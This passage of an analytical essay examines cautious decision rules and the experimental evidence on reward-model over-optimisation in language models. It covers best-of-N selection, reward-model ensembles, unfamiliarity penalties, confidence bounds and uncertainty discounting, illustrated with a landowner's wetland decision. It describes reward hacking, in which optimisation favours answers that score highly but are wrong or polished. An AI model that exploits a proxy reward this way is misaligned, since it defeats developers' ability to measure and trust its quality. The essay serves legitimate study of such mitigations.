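Minimax regret also avoids it in this case. Diluting every option in the same way shrinks every regret by the same factor, so she prefers the edge throughout. She can still change her mind when an option disappears. If the quarry were on offer, she would sign up to drain. If the quarry offer then lapsed before work began, she would pay to cancel the draining.

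Softer versions of the worst-case rule also reverse their ranking of the two plans after the draw. Averaging over the worst tenth gives the same scores as taking the minimum, with draining at 50 and the edge at 20 before the draw, and −400 and 30 after it. With B = 100, the formula that Hahami and colleagues derived gives draining 60 and the edge 30 before the draw, and −176 and 39 after it. Quantilizers have a related problem, because quantilizing each decision separately gives different behaviour from quantilizing once over complete plans.

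A risk-averse agent with a single concave utility function avoids this problem because it satisfies independence, and the landowner can imitate it. She can apply the penalty to every final outcome, instead of averaging over the draw first and then penalising disagreement between the candidates. If she maximises the expected value of −exp(−*u*/100) over both the draw and the candidates, she prefers the edge both before and after the draw, so she has no reason to buy a commitment from a firm. Her decision still depends on where each candidate's zero is set. If she added 500 to u2, she would choose to drain under the same formula.

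## What caution costs and whether it works

The landowner will never find out whether she valued her wetland correctly, but developers of language models can often check a reward model, their proxy for utility, against an answer key or a stronger reward model. Most of the measured evidence about cautious rules comes from tests of this kind, where the proxy's errors can be measured.

### Choosing the best of N

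The simplest way to optimise a reward model is *best-of-N*. The language model writes N answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. A larger N means stronger optimisation. Best-of-N resembles a quantilizer with *q* = 1/N because both make any answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single attempt. For best-of-N, this limit holds because an answer has to be among the N to be picked.

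As the number of sampled answers (N) grows, the true quality of the highest-scoring one often rises at first and then falls. Suppose 10% of answers are right and score 1, 89.9% are wrong and score 0, and 0.1% are wrong but polished in a way that scores 2. A single answer is right 10% of the time, the highest-scoring of 10 is right 65% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 44 is right 95% of the time. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 is right only 37% of the time, because a sample that large usually includes a polished wrong answer.

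Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, explain the decline the same way. A reward model is fairly accurate on typical answers, but as N grows, best-of-N picks answers less and less like those the reward model was trained on. Some of these score well because of their length or formatting rather than their reasoning.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to study this decline, called *over-optimisation*, systematically. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then used the gold model to score the answers that the smaller models rated highly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that larger reward models and more training data reduced over-optimisation in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's study but did not remove it.

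### Ensembles of reward models

Coste and colleagues used the same design to test whether several reward models are safer than one. They trained five on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. In some tests they also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a coefficient λ times the variance.

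Suppose four of the five models score an answer at 1 and the fifth scores it at −1. The answer's mean score is 0.6, its lowest score is −1, and the third rule with λ = 0.5 gives it 0.28. If all five models score a plainer answer at 0.5, it gets 0.5 under every rule. Averaging therefore picks the disputed answer, while the two cautious rules pick the plainer one.

In best-of-N selection, the cautious rules showed no over-optimisation even at N = 12,500, while averaging over-optimised when the labels were noisy. But all three rules, including averaging, scored up to about 30% higher than a single reward model with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. (These percentages depend on the zero point of the gold model's scale.) Much of the gain therefore seems to come from combining five models, which cancels some of their random errors. Caution mainly added protection against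 over-optimisation at high N.

Coste and colleagues also trained the language model by reinforcement learning, using the same three rules. The cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a strength of 0.01, eliminated the rest without noticeably lowering true quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, and it lowered true quality significantly. A cautious score can therefore protect against over-optimisation with less loss of quality than a tight limit on optimisation.

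An ensemble protects only against errors its members don't share. Suppose each of five reward models has a 10% chance of overrating a certain bad answer. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it one time in 100,000. If they all inherited the error from the same pretrained model, all five overrate it one time in ten, with no disagreement to reveal the error.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues soon found that this matters in practice. According to Yu and colleagues, they showed that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it. Hahami and colleagues add that using the ensemble's lowest score sometimes did worse than using the mean, which they attribute to ensembles that were too small or whose members were too alike. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites a further finding that ensembles work better when developers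 pretrain each member separately, with a different random seed. But that is expensive, and Coste and colleagues had recommended ensembles as cheap because all the members could start from one pretrained model.

Some later work further reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* puts several small output layers on one shared network and takes the lowest score. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies a lowest-score rule to a training method that has no separate reward model. It trains several copies of the language model and estimates an answer's reward from how much training has raised each copy's probability of giving it. In both designs the ensemble members share a starting point, so they may also share errors.

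### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues' method needs only one reward model and no new human ratings. They train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using answers that the language model wrote to ordinary practice questions. The network predicts well for answers like those and poorly for unusual ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. They multiply this error by a chosen weight and subtract the result from the reward model's score.

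They tested it with a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for values of N from 1 to 512. The true reward was whether the answer was right. They trained the second network only on grade-school maths but also used it on two harder sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Rule for choosing an answer | Grade-school maths | Harder maths | Other hard reasoning |
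|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Highest reward after the penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Most familiar | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On grade-school maths, the penalty improved results by 9.6 percentage points at N = 512. The gain would have been only 3.3 points for a developer who already knew the best N for each rule. Yu and colleagues also report a 15.5% improvement, but that figure is relative and compares the cautious rule at its best N with the ordinary rule at N = 512.

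On the harder questions, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. On the last set, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 512 was right less than 2% of the time. Subtracting a penalty from such inaccurate scores only partly corrects them.

Some of the improvement comes from formatting. The maths instructions asked for the final number after a particular marker, and most of the ordinary answers used to train the second network followed them. Yu and colleagues note that on easier questions many answers reach the right number but present it wrongly, and the penalty filters these out. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer with the marker from 976th to first.

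Larger versions of the second network predicted the reward model's representations more accurately but chose slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues think this is because the larger versions could also predict the representations of unusual answers, and so no longer flagged those answers.

### Confidence bounds and discounts

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to ask how much a reward model's scores might change if people had rated a different sample of answers. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, fitted a reward model to about 42,000 comparisons drawn from the ratings of 1,500 people. Their model allows some raters to be more reliable than others. They computed a confidence interval for each answer's reward and chose the answer with the highest lower bound.

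They then generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts and used a separate reward model as the judge. The last column shows a different kind of caution, which penalises an answer for its distance from what the language model usually writes.

| N | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound | Highest estimate after the distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 387.2 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 358.8 |
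| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 359.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 352.9 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 342.5 |

The lower bound helped at every N, but by less than 6 points, and Liu and colleagues give no margins of error. Both rules lost about 50 points between N = 40 and N = 128, so the lower bound hardly slowed the decline. Setting N to 40 instead of 128 gained roughly nine times as many points as using the lower bound.

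The distance penalty did far better than either. Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty based on KL divergence, but it scored below plain best-of-N at every N, so penalizing unusual answers doesn't always help.

The confidence interval probably misses the errors that matter most. It measures the uncertainty from having a limited number of ratings, and it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features the model uses. If that assumption is wrong, more ratings will narrow the interval around a wrong number. Similarly, a landowner who asked thousands of people to value her wetland without telling them about the flood would get a precise but wrong estimate.

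In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) measures uncertainty by the disagreement among five estimates of an action's value and among three simulated human raters. The method divides the average estimated value by a number that grows with both kinds of disagreement. In a small grid world, an ordinary learner entered a trap with a deceptively high reward about 16 times per episode, while a learner using this method almost never entered it.

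This is weak evidence because Singha built part of the warning into the simulation by making one rater's scores five times as noisy at the trap as elsewhere. The discounted learner's true return was −4.0, which is what it would get by taking all 40 steps at −0.1 each without reaching the goal. Singha also reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return, but the returns given, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

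Dividing an action's estimated value to account for doubt also makes bad actions look better. If the estimate is −10 and the method divides it by 2, the action scores −5. The rule is therefore cautious only about actions with positive estimated values, and like the worst-case rule, it depends on where zero is set.

### What caution costs when the score is right

These experiments provide much less evidence about the downside of caution, because they concentrate on reward models that go wrong. To measure the downside, a test would use an accurate reward model and compare quality with and without the penalty.

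In the earlier example, 0.1% of answers scored 2 but were worth nothing. At N = 1,000, a cautious rule that rejected them would raise the average value from 0.37 to about 1. If those answers really were worth 2, plain best-of-1,000 would average about 1.63, and the cautious rule would still average 1. Caution therefore gains 0.63 in the first case and loses 0.63 in the second, although the scores are identical in both. Here, caution raises the expected value only if the rare high scorers are more likely than not to be worthless.

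The best available evidence on how much caution hurts performance is indirect. Yu and colleagues compared their measure of unfamiliarity with a cruder one, in which the second network learns to predict the output of a random network. At the strongest setting, the cruder measure lowered the best accuracy on grade-school maths from 78.9% to 77.0%. Their own measure raised the best accuracy at every setting, but choosing purely by familiarity was slightly too conservative when N was small and the reward model was still reliable. When Liu and colleagues added the lower bound to four versions of best-of-N, at five values of N each, the judge's score fell in 3 of the 20 comparisons, by at most 1.2 points.

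Some methods seem to reduce performance more. Yu and colleagues criticise an approach by Huang and colleagues that limits the chi-squared divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. The method prevented quality from falling as N grew, but for most of the models tested it struggled to beat plain best-of-N at a well-chosen N. Yu and colleagues think this is because it suppresses all unusual answers equally, including good ones. Singha found that a very strong discount stopped the learner from exploring and lowered its returns.

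In a simulated walking task, Singha's discounted learner earned a return of about 110, compared with about 350 for ordinary learners. Singha counts this as a success because a reference walker that avoided jerky movements earned about 108. Without that reference, the lower return would look like a loss of two thirds of the value. The proxy alone isn't enough to tell whether a cautious agent has avoided a mistake or missed an opportunity.

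Yu and colleagues prove that caution helps in a simplified model, where both the true reward and the learned reward are weighted sums of an answer's features. If the reward model's errors are independent of true quality and vary as much as true quality does, plain best-of-N gets about 71% of the quality of the best available answer, however large N is, while the cautious rule's share approaches 100% as N grows. But they assume that the true reward depends only on familiar features, so being unusual can never make an answer better. This removes the main drawback of caution. The assumption may be reasonable for grade-school maths, which has few brilliant but unusual answers, but it is much less reasonable for research or strategy, where a new idea may be worth more than all the familiar ones.

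### Setting the penalty

The soft worst-case formula that Hahami and colleagues derived covers all three ensemble rules, so it can help developers choose λ. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution and B is the price the adversary pays for changing their probabilities, the formula gives

λ = 1/(2B)

Choosing the coefficient therefore means assuming how wrong the reward model could be. The λ of 0.5 that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-N corresponds to B = 1. Hahami and colleagues set B equal to the strength of the KL penalty for simplicity. But Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 when they trained by reinforcement learning, and setting B to that value would make λ equal to 50. The disputed answer above would then score −31.4, although none of the five models scores it below −1. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, and this comparison suggests that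 developers should still tune λ and the strength of the KL penalty separately.

The formula also requires a reliable uncertainty estimate. With five reward models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. Ordinary training makes this worse, because it treats a choice that 51% of people prefer the same as one that 99% prefer. Hahami and colleagues suspect that a hand-tuned λ works partly because it compensates for such errors. If so, a coefficient that works for one set of reward models may not work for another. When extreme errors are common, Hahami and colleagues suggest averaging over the worst part of the distribution instead, as CVaR does.

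### When the lower bound cannot choose

Even with perfect data and unlimited computing power, pessimism can fail to pick an answer. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a simple setting in which every answer is either good (1) or bad (0). The learner is given some questions with labelled answers. For a new question, it receives a list of answers from a language model and must pick a good one. If the language model gives a good answer at least 10% of the time, a list of 44 answers has at least a 99% chance of containing a good one.

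A pessimistic learner keeps every reward function that both fits the data and rates at least one answer on the list as good. It gives each answer the lowest score that any of these functions assigns, and picks an answer that scores 1.

Pessimism sometimes works perfectly. Suppose the possible answers to each question run from mild to extreme, and everything up to some unknown cutoff is good. At least one answer on the list is good, so the mildest must be good. It scores 1 under every remaining reward function, so the pessimistic learner picks it. A learner that first chose a single good-or-bad reward function would have to guess where the cutoff lies for each new question, and would often guess wrong.

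In the example where pessimism fails, each question has just two possible answers, A and B. The learner knows that A is good for every question except perhaps one, and that B is good for that one. It doesn't know which question is the exception. The other answer to a question may be good or bad. Suppose a new question comes up that was not in the training data, and both answers are on the list:

1. This may be an ordinary question for which B is bad, so B's lowest score is 0.
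2. This may be the exceptional question, and A may be bad for it, so A's lowest score is also 0.

The lower bound gives both answers 0, so the learner has no reason to choose A, even though A is clearly better. If there are 1,000 questions the learner hasn't seen, each equally likely to be the exception, and the other answer is good half the time, A has a 99.95% chance of being good and B has about a 50% chance. Minimax regret doesn't help either, because each answer could be bad while the other is good.

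The lowest score ignores how many reward functions give an answer a low score and how plausible those functions are. The landowner's choice depended on a far-fetched candidate for the same reason. Milder forms of pessimism avoid this problem here. With the probabilities above, the mean minus half the variance would favour A by a wide margin. The example is therefore an argument against taking the minimum over every reward function that fits the data, not against penalising uncertainty in general.

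Hanneke and colleagues propose a tournament instead. The learner trains on pairs of answers, one good and one bad, to predict which is good. For a new question, it compares every pair of answers on the list and picks the answer with the most wins. Suppose the list has *g* good answers and *b* bad ones, and the learner judges every pair of a good and a bad answer correctly. Each good answer then wins at least *b* times, and each bad answer wins at most *b* − 1 times, so the winner must be good.

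In the example, always preferring A would be wrong for at most one question. If that question were common, the training data would almost certainly have included it. A question that comes up 1% of the time has less than a 1% chance of being missing from 500 training examples. Unlike the pessimistic rule, the tournament therefore allows a small risk of error on a rare question. The tournament's guarantee also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the labels are correct.

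### Decisions that happen only once

Accepting a small risk on a rare question makes sense when there are many questions and no single mistake is a disaster. But a decision about a wetland, a dam or a new kind of AI system may itself be the rare question. The experiments are a poor guide to such decisions, partly because they report averages. If a method had a one-in-1,000 chance of giving a disastrous answer on each prompt, a test with 805 prompts would produce no disastrous answers 45% of the time.

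The researchers could also see the right answers while they adjusted their methods. Coste and colleagues report the penalty strengths that gave the best final true score. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a weight of 0.2 on unfamiliarity gained 1.3 percentage points at N = 512, and a weight of 0.8 gained 9.8. Someone who had to choose the weight without seeing the right answers might get very little of the benefit.

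If the landowner subtracts λ times the variance from each action's mean utility, she should switch from draining to the edge once λ exceeds about 0.0005. But she has no past decisions with known results that she could use to decide whether λ should be 0.0001 or 0.001. A λ of 0.5 worked well for reward models, but it doesn't suit her utility scale, where it would give draining a score of −11,200.

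With only three actions to compare, she has little reason to fear over-optimisation. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, quality was still rising between N = 20 and N = 40. Her case for caution therefore has to rest on her uncertainty about draining. Over-optimisation would become a greater concern if she asked a program to search thousands of plans for her land. A capable program might find errors that a few hundred answers from a small language model would not reveal.

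Familiarity may also be a poor guide for her. People have drained wetlands for centuries, so a program that learned what is normal from farm records might not flag draining hers as unusual, but it might flag an unfamiliar way of restoring it. Unfamiliarity is a useful warning when a proxy is reliable in familiar cases, but if people have always undervalued wetlands, the proxy is wrong in those cases too.

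Two of the findings could still help her. Ensembles work better when their members don't share a starting point, so she would learn more from an ecologist, a farmer and a flood engineer who had not discussed the land with each other than from five valuers who use the same handbook. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, limiting the search helped more than scoring options more carefully. If a program proposes plans for her land, she could first have it consider forty plans rather than a thousand, and then decide how to penalise plans for uncertainty.
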